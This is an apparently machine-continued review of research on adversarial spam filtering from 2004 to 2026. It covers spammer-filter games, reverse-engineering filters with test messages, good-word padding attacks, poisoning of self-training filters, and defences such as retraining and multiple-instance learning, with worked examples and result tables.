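In every round, the adversary-aware filter did better than a naive Bayes filter without the correction, and its advantage was largest at a penalty of 1000. But the filter's average utility kept alternating between two values, which surprised the authors until they traced the cause to the good words.

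Take "meeting" from the earlier example, with its 7% of legitimate mail and 2% of undisguised spam, and suppose that four out of five spam messages need a disguise:

| Round | What the spammer adds | Spam containing "meeting" | Log odds of "meeting" in the next model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training mail | nothing | 2% | −1.25 |
| 1 | "meeting" | 80% | +2.44 |
| 2 | other good words | 2% | −1.25 |
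| 3 | "meeting" | 80% | +2.44 |

In round 1 the spammer adds "meeting" because it lowers the score. The next model is trained on mail in which most spam contains the word, so "meeting" counts as a sign of spam and he switches to other good words. Because the new spam lacks "meeting", the following model treats it as a good word again, and he goes back to it. (The paper says an abandoned word regains "high" log odds, but this must be a mistake for "low", since good words have negative values.) The other words follow the same cycle one round behind. The average utility probably takes two values because one group of words makes a better disguise than the other.

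The cycle depends on training each model on only one round of mail. If the model were trained on the mail from all rounds, and each round were the same size, a single round of heavy use would leave "meeting" looking like spam until about round 15. The spammer would cycle through his good words more slowly and would have to use weaker ones in the meantime. The oscillation is therefore due as much to this training schedule as to the game.

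Every round also reuses the same underlying messages with new disguises. In round 5, each side's model was trained on earlier versions of the messages it will score, which makes the later rounds easier than a stream of new mail would be.

The authors defended their assumption of an unsophisticated spammer by comparing his naive Bayes model of the filter with the real filter. The two performed almost equally well, so they argued that he was not reacting to a "crippled" opponent. But they used each round's disguised mail, which did not include the original version of any message he had disguised. Naive Bayes would block most of those originals, while the real filter would deliver them. The spammer therefore can't learn from his model that the easiest way past the filter is to stop disguising his messages.

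### Old mail, tested out of order

Androutsopoulos and colleagues acknowledged that messages from the Linguist list are more specialised than most people's mail, but noted that they are less uniform than one might expect, because they include software announcements and the occasional angry reply. They thought the collection was good enough for preliminary conclusions until a better one became available. Fawcett's *"In vivo" spam filtering* (2003), which Dalvi and colleagues cite, left open whether mailing-list messages could represent real inboxes.

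The specialised vocabulary probably affects the 2004 results in two opposite ways. Words such as "linguistics" are common on the list and almost absent from spam, so they are unusually strong good words. Adding 20 of them is enough to disguise every spam message, which exaggerates the damage to the plain filter. The same words put most legitimate messages far below the blocking threshold, where the correction cannot affect them, so the adversary-aware filter looks safer than it would in an inbox full of invoices and newsletters.

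Ling-Spam also lacks much of what a working filter sees. Cormack points out that it has no header information except the subject line, and that its builders removed the formatting. The tests therefore cover only the choice of words and leave out much of Graham-Cumming's catalogue of tricks, such as invisible text and fake tags.

Cross-validation ignores the order in which messages arrived, so a filter can train on March's spam to catch February's. This favors the filter because spam comes in waves. Fawcett tracked individual words through one archive of spam from 2002 and found that several terms from a Nigerian money scam surged together in a single week. When a wave like that is split across ten parts, the filter trains on most of it before being tested on the rest. Ling-Spam's builders removed repeats only within the same day, so a spam message that came back a week later may appear in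 both the training and the test mail.

The share of spam also changes over time. In one month of one person's mail, Fawcett found that the daily share ranged from 32% to 90%. As the share rose across that range, the average utility of a filter that catches no spam would fall from +0.36 to −0.80.

Dalvi and colleagues could hardly have tested in time order because, as Fawcett warned, the public collections lacked reliable dates. *Spam Filtering with Naive Bayes* (2006) later introduced six better collections, which combine the legitimate mail of individual Enron employees with fresh spam, keep the messages in time order, and vary the proportion of spam as it varies in practice.

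A filter can do much better on a convenient collection than on the mail a person actually receives. Cormack describes a naive Bayes filter from 1998 that missed 1.7% of the spam in a selected collection and blocked no legitimate mail. On all the mail that one person received in the following week, it missed 20% of the spam and blocked 1.7% of the legitimate messages. The one-week test included only 222 messages.

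Cormack also warns against dismissing cross-validation results out of hand, because every experiment rests on limiting assumptions and simple tests are a sensible way to find methods worth testing more realistically. The 2004 tests serve that purpose well, showing that the algorithms run fast enough to use, that the lower bound is good enough in practice, and that a filter that correctly predicts the disguise can undo nearly all of the damage.

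### A spammer who never surprises the filter

In every scenario, the filter had complete information about the spammer, so the tests don't show what happens when its prediction of the spammer's disguise is wrong. In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek called the assumption of perfect knowledge in earlier work unrealistic.

Tests against real spammers would have been much harder to run. A recipient sees only the mail that arrives. Cormack notes that a sender's behaviour is also difficult to model because it may change in response to the filter. He considers game-theoretic models of how filters influence people hard to validate too, because the usual study designs are generally infeasible.

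However, the authors could have tested some departures from the model with the program and mail they already had. For example, they could have left a share of the spam unaltered, or let the simulated spammer pay by the character while the filter assumed a fixed price per word.

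## Tests in which each side knows less about the other

Later researchers dropped the assumption of complete information, first for the spammer and then for the filter. In 2005, Daniel Lowd of the University of Washington and Christopher Meek of Microsoft Research studied a spammer who has to learn how the filter works by sending it messages. Starting in 2019, a group of statisticians based mainly in Madrid studied a filter that has to estimate the spammer's goals.

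### Reverse engineering by test messages

The spammer in Lowd and Meek's model cannot see inside the filter, but he can find out whether it blocks any given message, for example by sending the message to his own test account. He starts with the advertisement he would most like to send, one message that the filter blocks, and one that it delivers. He also knows how undesirable each change to the advertisement would be for him. Lowd and Meek also assume he knows which features the filter uses, which they admit is an idealisation. Rios Insua and colleagues call such partial knowledge a "gray box" and consider it the most common situation in security.

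Write a(x) for the cost of turning the ideal advertisement into the message x. The minimal adversarial cost is then

the smallest a(x) among all messages x that the filter delivers.

Lowd and Meek call the spammer's problem adversarial classifier reverse engineering. He must find a message that gets past the filter at the lowest possible cost, which in the 2004 game is the cost of the minimum-cost camouflage. If that is too hard, he can accept a k-approximate solution, a delivered message that costs at most k times the minimum. A kind of filter is "k-learnable" if some procedure always finds such a message with polynomially many tests, meaning that the number of tests grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of features and of the space needed to write down the filter's weights and the two starting messages.

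The spammer doesn't need to learn the weights. With yes-or-no features that could be hopeless, because even deciding whether a given word can ever change the verdict is NP-complete. Lowd and Meek prove this by showing that it is as hard as deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. But if every change costs one unit, he can always get within twice the minimum cost:

1. Start from the delivered message and list every word in which it differs from the advertisement. Each difference is a change.
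2. Undo the changes one at a time. If the filter still delivers the message, leave the change undone. Otherwise, put it back.
3. Try replacing any two of the remaining changes with a single new one, and keep the swap if the filter delivers the result.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until neither saves anything.

Suppose the spam message in the linguistics example contains "offer", and leaving that word out would lower the score by 0.3. The spammer also has a genuine post from the mailing list that lacks "offer" and contains "linguistics", "thesis" and "seminar", but is otherwise the same as his advertisement to the filter. These four changes lower the score by 3.0, and the gap is 2.30. He sees only the verdicts, not the second column:

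| Test message | Drop in log odds | Verdict | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| put "offer" back | 2.7 | deliver | three changes left |
| also drop "linguistics" | 1.5 | block | keeps "linguistics" |
| also drop "thesis" | 1.9 | block | keeps "thesis" |
| also drop "seminar" | 2.0 | block | keeps "seminar" |
| "meeting" instead of "linguistics" and "thesis" | 2.0 | block | no swap |
| "meeting" instead of "linguistics" and "seminar" | 2.1 | block | no swap |
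| "meeting" instead of "thesis" and "seminar" | 2.5 | deliver | two changes left |

(The table omits the swaps that remove "offer" again, which all fail.) Another round finds nothing better, so the spammer ends up with "meeting" and "linguistics", the cheapest disguise, without having seen any of the weights.

The procedure can also stop short of the cheapest disguise, but never at more than twice its cost. Suppose the cheapest disguise has m changes and the spammer has stopped with more than 2m. The m changes together close the gap, so the best of them covers at least a share of 1/m. Step 2 has made sure that every change he still has is necessary, so any 2m of them fall short of closing the gap. Sort those 2m into m pairs, and at least one pair must cover less than 1/m of the gap. Replacing that pair with the best change from the cheapest disguise would save a unit and still get the message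 through, so step 3 would have found the swap and he would not have stopped. (If the two disguises share changes, the same argument applies to the ones they don't share.)

The number of tests is polynomial because each successful step lowers the spammer's cost by one unit, and a round tries at most every combination of three features. The guarantee does not cover a spammer whose costs are counted per character, as in one of the 2004 tests. If features could take any numerical value, he could get as close to the minimum cost as he liked, even with unequal costs, by estimating the weights and then changing only the feature with the largest effect per unit of cost.

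### The Hotmail filters

Lowd and Meek tried the attack on two filters, a naive Bayes filter and a maximum-entropy filter, that they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages labelled by hand by the recipients. Both filters used almost 290,000 yes-or-no features and added up word weights, but they fitted the weights differently. Lowd and Meek set both to block 10% of the legitimate test mail, a very high rate, although they thought that inconsistent labels exaggerated it.

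The spammer could not use all 290,000 features. He had one of three word lists: 23,000 words from a spelling dictionary, the 1,000 English words most common in the training mail, or 1,000 random English words that the filter recognised. Each change, whether he added a word or disguised one, cost one unit. Lowd and Meek ran the attack 1,000 times for each filter and list, with two shortcuts that greatly reduce the number of swaps to test. The table gives the medians, with the worst case in brackets:

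| Filter and word list | Changes | Cost relative to the minimum | Test messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive Bayes, dictionary | 23 (723) | 1.136 (1.5) | 261,000 (6,472,000) |
| Naive Bayes, frequent words | 34 (761) | 1.105 (1.5) | 25,000 (656,000) |
| Naive Bayes, random words | 31 (759) | 1.120 (1.5) | 23,000 (755,000) |
| Maximum entropy, dictionary | 10 (49) | 1.167 (1.5) | 119,000 (646,000) |
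| Maximum entropy, frequent words | 12 (72) | 1.108 (1.5) | 10,000 (95,000) |
| Maximum entropy, random words | 12 (64) | 1.158 (1.5) | 9,000 (78,000) |

The maximum-entropy filter was easier to beat because it had more words with large weights, so fewer changes were enough.

The table excludes runs in which the spammer never found a first word that changed the filter's verdict. This happened in 16.3% of the naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of the others. Lowd and Meek expected that the spammer could usually find such a word by starting from a different pair of messages.

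The cost ratios probably make the short lists look better than they are, because the minimum was probably computed separately for each list. If every list had shared the same minimum, the median of 34 changes with the frequent words could hardly have been within 11% of it, since the dictionary needed only 23. Dividing 23 by the dictionary's ratio of 1.136 gives a minimum of about 20 changes, and 34 is about 70% more than that.

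### How far full knowledge overstates the spammer

The 2004 model's assumption of full knowledge only slightly overstates the skill of a patient spammer with a dictionary, who typically makes about three more changes than he needs. But the model leaves out the time it takes to find those changes. At one test message per second, the median dictionary attack on naive Bayes takes three days and the longest takes 75. With 1,000 frequent words, the median falls to about seven hours, but the spammer then needs 11 more changes.

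On their conference poster, Lowd and Meek call the number of queries reasonable because the spammer can send them in parallel. That is plausible for a service like Hotmail, where he can open his own accounts and one filter protects a huge number of readers. It is much less plausible for a filter trained on one person's mail, where even Graham-Cumming's 10,000 messages were not worth the effort. The filter may also change during the search, and Lowd and Meek left open whether what the spammer learns would remain useful against a frequently retrained filter. They considered the number of queries reasonable in the average case, but they had designed the procedure to be general and easy to analyse, and they expected that a spammer who knew something about mail could manage with significantly fewer.

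The spammer's ignorance can even help him against the adversary-aware filter. After the first four tests in the example, his message contained "linguistics", "thesis" and "seminar". If he stopped there, because he was impatient or because "meeting" was not on his list, he would have found by chance the disguise that omits the strongest good word and gets past both filters. The filter would stop him if it counted disguises that tie for the lowest cost, because Lowd and Meek's procedure always ends at a message in which a single added word determines whether it is blocked or delivered.

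A spammer who sends test messages also breaks Assumption 2, since he is testing whichever filter is actually running. If that is the adversary-aware filter, his best test is to send his advertisement unaltered, which usually gets through.

### A filter that is unsure about the spammer

The filter has the harder guess, because it cannot send test messages to the spammer. Adversarial risk analysis is a method of advising one side in a conflict that treats the opponent's decisions as random. Naveiro and colleagues used it to replace the known quantities of the 2004 game with probability distributions. In their spam example, the filter's designer is unsure about four things:

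- **Gains and losses.** The spammer gains about 5 units if a spam message gets through and loses about 5 if the filter catches it. Both have gamma distributions, a flexible family for positive quantities, with a small spread.
- **Cost per word.** Any value between 0.4 and 0.6 is equally likely.
- **Appetite for risk.** The spammer's utility is e raised to the power of ρ times his net gain, which makes him something of a gambler. Any ρ between 0.4 and 0.6 is equally likely.
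- **His estimate of being caught.** For each possible version of the message, this is a random number between 0 and 1.

The program draws these values at random 1,000 times to estimate the weight of each possible original in the filter's sum.

With these utilities, the spammer gains by adding a word at cost c if it multiplies his estimated chance of delivery by more than about e^(ρc). This threshold is e^0.25, or 1.28, in the middle of the assumed ranges, and it ranges from 1.17 to 1.43. A word that raises his estimated chance from 50% to 60%, a factor of 1.2, is therefore worth adding in some draws but not in others, so the filter gives that disguise a weight between 0 and 1.

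The last item, the spammer's estimate of his chance of being caught, is the hardest to model because it depends on how he thinks the filter models him, which depends on how the filter models his expectations, and so on. Naveiro and colleagues stop after the first step. They centre his estimate on the filter's probability that the altered message is spam and let the designer choose how widely the estimate varies.

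### Results on three collections

Their main test used Spambase, a public set of 4,601 emails, of which 1,813 are spam, with 54 word features. They trained on three quarters of the mail, tested on the rest, and repeated this with 100 random splits. The simulated spammer could add at most one word, and he knew exactly how likely the filter was to catch him. In a second test he could add up to two words, and the researchers added the Enron and Ling-Spam collections. To save time, this version of their filter checked only a random half of the possible originals. The baseline was an ordinary naive Bayes filter. Rios Insua and colleagues give its result on unaltered mail:

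| Mail | Filter | Accuracy | Legitimate mail blocked | Spam missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spambase, unaltered | naive Bayes | 88.6% | 6.8% | 19% |
| Spambase, one word added | naive Bayes | 76.1% | 6.8% | 50% |
| Spambase, one word added | risk analysis | 91.9% | 1.9% | 17.7% |
| Spambase, two words | naive Bayes | 72.4% | 6.6% | 60.1% |
| Spambase, two words | risk analysis | 90.4% | 3.7% | 18.7% |
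| Enron, two words | naive Bayes | 53.4% | 28.3% | 100% |
| Enron, two words | risk analysis | 82.4% | 13.2% | 30.5% |
| Ling-Spam, two words | naive Bayes | 80.0% | 4.0% | 100% |
| Ling-Spam, two words | risk analysis | 95.8% | 3.9% | 5.7% |

(Both papers print 0.680 as the share of legitimate mail that naive Bayes blocked in the first two rows. The accuracy figures only add up with 0.068.)

The gains are large, but a filter that blocks 13% of legitimate mail is unusable. Even the 3.9% rate on Ling-Spam would mean blocking about 94 of its 2,412 legitimate messages, while the 2004 filter blocked none. The comparison is rough because these filters did not have the 2004 thresholds.

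On Spambase the new filter did better under attack than naive Bayes did on unaltered mail. Naveiro and colleagues give the same explanation as Dalvi and colleagues did in 2004, that the filter blocks fewer legitimate messages. The filter therefore has a milder form of the 2004 weakness against spam sent as written. In the linguistics example, the unaltered message has a gap of 2.30. Ignoring other messages that could have been altered into this one, the filter would block it only if the designer believed that at least one spammer in ten (e^−2.30) would send it unaltered. The simulated spammer had little reason to send spam unaltered, so the tests hardly measure this weakness.

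### When the filter's beliefs are wrong

In those tests, the designer's distributions were centred on the simulated spammer's true values, so the filter was uncertain but right on average. Naveiro and colleagues also tested wrong assumptions by setting the spammer's estimate of its chance of being caught at varying distances from the value the designer assumed. They compared a filter that treated the assumed value as known, as standard game theory would, with one that used a distribution around it.

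The first filter treated the spammer's estimate as known, and the second allowed for uncertainty about it. When the estimate was close to the value the filters assumed, they did about equally well, though the second did worse if it allowed for far more uncertainty than there was. When the estimate was far off, the first filter lost accuracy, while the second stayed above 89% throughout. That comparison favoured the second filter, because the errors in the estimate came from the same family of distributions that it assumed. With errors of a different kind, it still stayed above 87%, compared with 76.1% for naive Bayes under the ordinary one-word attack.

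This is the best direct evidence that the correction can still work when the filter's assumptions about the spammer are wrong. But the researchers varied only one assumption. The spammer's gain, his cost per word and the limit of one added word still matched the filter's assumptions.

Gallego and colleagues extended the method to any kind of classifier and to more than two classes, and tested it on malicious software. They described each program by 76 yes-or-no features and sorted the programs into trojans, adware, viruses and harmless files. An ordinary classifier got 68% right on unaltered files and 52% when the attacker could change one feature. Modelling the attacker's motives raised this to 66%. A simpler defence, which assumed that any one feature was equally likely to have changed, stayed at 52%. The defence therefore had to account for what the attacker would want to change, as well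 as how much he could change. Here too, the defender's beliefs about the attacker were centred on the truth.

### The sequels from 2021 to 2026

In *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, Roussillon and Loiseau (2021) use a Bayesian game in which the defender does not know the attacker's objective. They show that threshold rules with few parameters describe the game's equilibria. Rios Insua and colleagues object that Bayesian games in general still assume too much, because both players must share the same beliefs about which types of opponent exist and how common they are.

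The Madrid group has since moved away from spam. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, model the attacker as a probability distribution over the altered versions he might make of each item. Their "reactive" defence infers the possible originals of a received item, like the 2004 correction. Their "proactive" defence trains on simulated attacks. They write that the sampling method of Gallego and colleagues scales poorly as the number of features grows, and that their reactive defence needs the whole training set for every prediction.

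Their main test used images of handwritten digits. This is how often four classifiers were right on unaltered images and under a strong attack that adjusts the image in 50 small steps:

| Defence | Unaltered images | Under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 96% | 6% |
| training on one fixed kind of attack | 87% | 14% |
| training on a random mixture of attacks | 97% | 70% |
| working backwards to the original | 89% | 81% |

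Working backwards held up best under this attack, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered images by seven points. In spam filtering, such a loss might include blocking legitimate mail. Training on the mixture did not lower accuracy on unaltered images, and the paper concentrates on the proactive defence for computational reasons. Two further papers, *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) and *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (2026), study the problem from the attacker's side. The second concerns tampering with training data, which the 2004 method assumes does not happen (Assumption 4).

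### Are rough guesses good enough?

Dalvi and colleagues answered this criticism by saying that designers can usually make rough guesses, and they left it to later work to test how well the method tolerates errors in those guesses. Whether that defence holds depends on which parameter the designer gets wrong.

Underestimating the spammer's gain does little harm. In the linguistics example the disguise costs 2, so the filter predicts the same disguise for any gain above 2. The filter catches even a disguise that costs more than the assumed gain, because it only has to find an original that lacks one of the added words, and adding that word costs one unit. Overestimating the gain is worse, because the filter then predicts disguises that cost spammers more than they gain, and it delivers their spam when it arrives unaltered. On the Hotmail filter the lowest-cost disguise typically took about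 20 changes, the same as the gain that Dalvi and colleagues assumed, so an error in either direction would affect a large share of the spam. A low guess is therefore safer, though it will bring back some of the plain filter's mistakes on legitimate mail.

Whether the spammer tries to add the fewest words or the fewest characters is harder to guess and matters more, since it determines which words he adds. Suppose the designer thinks the two equally likely. A message that contains "thesis" and "seminar" and has a gap of −0.20 could be a disguise only if he tries to add the fewest characters. If "thesis" occurs in 1% of undisguised spam, giving that possibility a weight of one half multiplies the message's probability under spam by 1 + 0.5 × 99 = 50.5. The gap rises to 3.72 and the filter blocks the message. It also blocks the disguises it expects from a spammer who tries to add the fewest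 words.

This protects the filter against both kinds of spammer, but the filter may now block a conference announcement that contains any of these combinations of words. On Spambase, the filter also blocked more legitimate mail and missed more spam as uncertainty about the spammer increased. Neither Naveiro and colleagues nor Gallego and colleagues tested a spammer who calculates his costs differently than the filter assumes.

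## Tests of word-insertion attacks and of other defences

A spammer can collect one list of good words and add words from it to every message, instead of working out a separate disguise for each. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek measured how well this works against naive Bayes and maximum-entropy filters trained on their Hotmail messages. They compared passive attacks, in which the spammer guesses which words are good, with active attacks, in which he finds out by sending test messages.

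The test measures an attack by how many added words it needs to get half of the currently blocked spam through. On the scale used, the weights of those words must add up to −1. No word in the naive Bayes filter had a weight below −0.13, so even a spammer who knew every weight would need at least eight words. The lowest weight in the maximum-entropy filter was −0.63, so two words with that weight would be enough.

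### Guessing good words

Lowd and Meek tried three ways of guessing which words a filter associates with legitimate mail. First, they picked words at random from a spelling dictionary, which was the simplest method. Second, they took the most common words in ordinary English, using Reuters news articles from 1987, samples of written and spoken British English, and Usenet messages from 1992. Third, they ranked words by how much more common they were in those texts than in a public archive of spam from April 2004. This last method imitates what a naive Bayes filter does in training, with public text standing in for the legitimate mail that the spammer cannot see.

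| Choice of words | Source | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | dictionary | none is enough | none is enough |
| Most common | Reuters | 1,350 | 1,420 |
| Most common | written English | 1,920 | 2,110 |
| Most common | spoken English | 1,470 | 1,040 |
| Most common | Usenet | 898 | 845 |
| Common in text, rare in spam | Reuters | 112 | 735 |
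| Common in text, rare in spam | written English | 133 | 305 |
| Common in text, rare in spam | spoken English | 159 | 256 |
| Common in text, rare in spam | Usenet | 257 | 149 |

Random dictionary words made spam easier to catch. Adding 132 of them would have raised a message's naive Bayes score by as much as the spammer needed to lower it. Lowd and Meek gave the same explanation as Graham-Cumming had a year earlier. Most mail was spam by then, and much of that spam contained random words, so an unusual word was more likely to come from a spammer than from a legitimate sender. Random dictionary words were still the most common attack on Bayesian filters in 2006, according to *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*, an article published that year in the computer-security magazine Virus Bulletin.

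The result is also evidence against Assumption 4 of the 2004 method, that nobody has tampered with the training mail. Spammers had added words to enough of the Hotmail spam to shift the weight of the average dictionary word.

Adding common words lowered the score, but so slowly that the added text would have been much longer than the advertisement. Choosing words that are rare in spam worked far better, although the best source of words for one filter was the worst for the other. A spammer who did not know which filter he faced would have needed about 256 words, from spoken English or Usenet. Lowd and Meek extrapolated all these counts from the typical weight of a word on each list, and several exceed the number of words on the list. For example, the estimate for common Reuters words was 1,350, but that list had only 1,000.

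### Finding good words by probing

An active spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it delivers. He removes words from the delivered message, then adds words from the blocked one, until the filter blocks it. The last two versions differ by a single word, so both are close to the filter's threshold. He then adds each dictionary word in turn to the version that the filter just barely blocks, and keeps every word that gets it delivered.

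Suppose the barely blocked message in the linguistics example has a gap of 0.5. "Meeting", "linguistics", "thesis" and "seminar" each lower the score by more than that, so the spammer finds all four. He misses "please", which lowers the score by only 0.1, but it would have helped him little.

To find the strongest words he adds a spam word first. If that word raises the score by 0.4, the gap becomes 0.9, and only "meeting" (1.3) and "linguistics" (1.2) still get the message through. By repeating this with other spam words he can sort the good words by strength without learning any weight. Lowd and Meek ran both versions 100 times against each filter, with a dictionary of 23,000 words:

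| Attack | Naive Bayes: words | Naive Bayes: test messages | Maximum entropy: words | Maximum entropy: test messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best guessed list | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| Any good words | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Strongest good words | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

Against naive Bayes, cutting the padding from 59 words to 29 took the spammer nearly 59,000 more test messages. Whether the extra tests are worthwhile depends on how many people the filter protects. Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 tests reasonable for a word list that gets 10 million messages past a filter, while 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. The search that needed fewer tests on average often needed fewer than that average, finding 100 good words in under 1,000 tests in more than 60% of runs.

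The maximum-entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes before any attack, but its large word weights again made it easier to fool. When Lowd and Meek retrained it with a tighter limit on the weights, every attack needed 60% to 100% more words, but it was still easier to fool than naive Bayes. Halving the share of legitimate mail that the filters blocked, from 10% to 5%, made the filters more vulnerable, as the 2004 calculations would predict.

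### Retraining on padded mail

Lowd and Meek considered two defences and rejected both. A filter could look for lists of unrelated words, but a spammer could search the web for real paragraphs containing many of the words he wants. A filter could also give some wrong verdicts on purpose to mislead a spammer who was testing it, but the spammer could repeat each test several times, and the filter's users would suffer from the errors.

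The only defence they found effective was frequent retraining. They tested it on 10,000 messages that Hotmail users had received in the first week of May 2004:

1. They split the messages into two halves.
2. In one half, they padded each spam message with random words from a list of 1,000 good words, one at a time, until the filter delivered it. If 100 words were not enough, they put the original message back.
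3. They added this half to the 500,000 training messages, in several copies so that it would carry some weight, and retrained the filter.
4. They measured how much spam the old and new filters blocked in the other half, with and without padding.

The table gives the change in blocked spam compared with the original filter on unpadded mail:

| Filter | Word list | Original filter, padded spam | Retrained filter, unpadded spam | Retrained filter, padded spam |
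| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive Bayes | any good words | −62.52% | +0.02% | +0.02% |
| Naive Bayes | strongest good words | −87.22% | +1.38% | +1.38% |
| Maximum entropy | any good words | −99.76% | +0.60% | +0.30% |
| Maximum entropy | strongest good words | −99.94% | +0.90% | −0.15% |

Retraining eliminated the damage. The figures for naive Bayes are identical with and without padding, probably because of the rule in step 2. If no message got past the retrained filter with 100 or fewer added words, every message reverted to its original text, so both tests used the same mail.

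The test favours the defence in several ways. The spammer apparently kept the same list of 1,000 words after the filter had learned from it, whereas a persistent spammer would probe the new filter and draw up another list. Lowd and Meek acknowledged this, writing that they "assume (and hope!)" that filters can retrain faster than spammers can find new words. They also chose the number of copies in step 3 by what worked best on the test mail, which inflates the result. Their retraining mail came with correct labels, but a working service would have to get many of its labels from users reporting spam that had already reached them.

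Lowd and Meek's table does not show how much legitimate mail was blocked. In 2004, Stern and colleagues had found that a filter trained on padded spam blocked more legitimate mail. Lowd and Meek normally compared filters at the same rate of blocked legitimate mail, 10%. If they did so here, a similar side effect should have appeared as a fall in blocked spam, and none did.

Graham-Cumming reviewed these experiments in 2006 and judged the attack "real, but either impractical or defeatable", as long as spammers get no feedback and filters retrain regularly. But retraining also lets the spammer influence what the filter learns. Graham-Cumming demonstrated this with a naive Bayes filter that trained itself on every message, using its own verdicts. He fed it spam whose body was a single random eight-letter word. Each new word enlarged the filter's spam vocabulary, which reduced the share of every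 genuine spam word. After 341,700 of these messages, the filter's catch rate on real spam had fallen from 99.80% to just under 97%. It let through 101 more of the 3,417 real spam messages, or one for about every 3,400 filler messages. He pointed out that purging rare words from the database would stop the attack.

An attacker can also try to get legitimate mail blocked by filling spam with so many ordinary words that the filter learns to treat them as signs of spam. In April 2008, a paper claimed that someone who controlled 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes useless this way. Mason (2008) replied in *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, that the idea was very similar to one he had published with Stern in 2004, and that he had not seen spammers using it.

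### Camouflage from real messages

A list of good words, unlike real text, looks odd to a human reader and perhaps to a program. Webb, Chitti and Pu (2006) therefore joined spam to portions of legitimate messages in *An experimental evaluation of spam filter performance and robustness against attack*. Their messages, about half a million spam and a similar number legitimate, came from many sources, so their filters resembled a shared server filter more than a personal one.

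Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, summarise tests by Webb and colleagues of four filters, which were naive Bayes, a support vector machine, LogitBoost and SpamProbe. Each filter was up to 98% accurate on ordinary mail. Accuracy dropped to between 50% and 75% on camouflaged messages, some with twice as much spam as legitimate text and some with the reverse. The researchers then trained the filters on equal numbers of normal and camouflaged messages, with every camouflaged message labelled as spam, and accuracy on camouflaged mail improved.

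In his 2008 dissertation, *Automatic identification and removal of low quality online information*, Webb described spammers and recipients as stuck in an arms race that retraining would not end. He proposed two ways out. One was to weight signs of spam and signs of legitimate mail unequally, so that innocent text could not cancel out an advertisement. The other was to judge a message by things other than its words, such as its links.

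Pu, Webb and colleagues (2006), in *Towards the Integration of Diverse Spam Filtering Techniques*, had already sketched a link filter. A spammer can surround his text with anything, but he earns nothing unless his link works, so in the terms of the 2004 game a working link is a feature he can change only at a high cost. The filter compares the linked websites with the user's interests, using the categories in search-engine directories, a list of approved addresses, and a learning filter that reads the site itself. It blocks the message if any linked site fails, which looks harsh on legitimate mail that links to a site outside the user's usual interests. Pu and colleagues left out their experimental results for lack of space.

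### Judging a message by its worst part

Jorgensen and colleagues kept to the words but changed how the filter combines them. They divide each message into parts and block it if any part looks like spam. This is an application of multiple-instance learning, in which each example is a collection of items and one positive item makes the whole collection positive. The filter estimates a spam probability for every part and multiplies:

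P(message is legitimate) = P(part 1 is legitimate) × P(part 2 is legitimate) × …

Suppose half of a message is an advertisement with a spam probability of 95%, and the other half is padding with a spam probability of 2%. The message is legitimate with probability 0.05 × 0.98, or about 5%, so the filter blocks it. A filter that added log odds would get 2.94 for the advertisement and −3.89 for the padding, for a total of −0.95, which is a spam probability of only 28%.

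The benefit depends on how the filter divides the message. The simplest method cuts it in the middle, since spammers usually put their padding at the beginning or the end. Another divides each word's frequency in spam by the sum of its frequencies in spam and legitimate mail, then puts words with high values in one part, low values in another, and neutral values in a third. With the word counts from the invented example at the start, "refinance" has a value of 0.20 ÷ 0.21, or 0.95, and "meeting" has 0.02 ÷ 0.22, or 0.09. No matter how many good words a spammer adds, they go into a different part from "refinance". Jorgensen and colleagues also tried two divisions based on the average spam message and the average legitimate one.

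They used 36,674 messages from a public 2006 collection, sorted by date into eleven blocks, and always trained on one block and tested on the next. That avoids the mixing of earlier and later mail in the 2004 tests. The training mail contained no added words. In each test block they padded a random half of the spam with up to 500 words from a list of 1,000 good ones. The filters looked at only 500 words, so about nine in ten of the added words had no effect. The table shows the share of all spam caught when each filter was set so that 90% of what it blocked was spam:

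| Filter | No padding | 500 words added to half of the spam |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Naive Bayes | 98.4% | 50.0% |
| Support vector machine | 98.4% | 53.1% |
| Logistic regression | 98.6% | 56.7% |
| Parts: based on subtracting averages | 97.4% | 56.5% |
| Parts: based on projecting onto averages | 93.8% | 60.7% |
| Parts: two halves | 97.2% | 67.3% |
| Parts: sorted by type of word | 96.3% | 92.7% |

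Half of the spam had no padding, so naive Bayes, at 50.0%, probably let nearly every padded message through. Of the divisions tested, only the one by type of word remained effective.

The filter that sorts words by type is somewhat less accurate than logistic regression when nobody attacks. A standard measure of ranking is the probability that a filter scores a random spam message above a random legitimate one. Without padding, this was 0.946 for the filter that sorts words by type and 0.981 for logistic regression. Logistic regression stayed ahead until the spammer added about 40 words.

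Jorgensen and colleagues also tried the simpler defence of ignoring good words altogether. Logistic regression restricted to spam-like words was immune to padding but never caught more than 72.3% of the spam. Good words are evidence that a message is legitimate, so a filter that discards them loses much of its ability to tell spam from legitimate mail.

### Stronger attacks on the same filters

In a harsher test, Jorgensen and colleagues gave the spammer complete information, as in the 2004 game. He knew the training mail and the 500 words, and added every good word among them to every spam message. Naive Bayes then caught 5.5% of the spam, logistic regression 5.7% and the support vector machine 3.4%. The filter that sorts words by type still caught 74.3%, but almost a quarter of what it blocked was legitimate mail. Jorgensen and colleagues considered every filter defeated for practical purposes.

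Cutting a message into halves works less well when a spammer spreads good words through the text, so that they outweigh the advertisement in both halves. Zhou, Jorgensen and Inge, in *Countering Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, give the example of a message whose three lines have "low", "mortgage" and "rate" in the middle, with good words on either side. A reader can still pick out the offer. When the researchers placed three good words before and after every six words of spam, the filter caught 50.6% of the spam, compared with 67.3% when all the good words were at the end.

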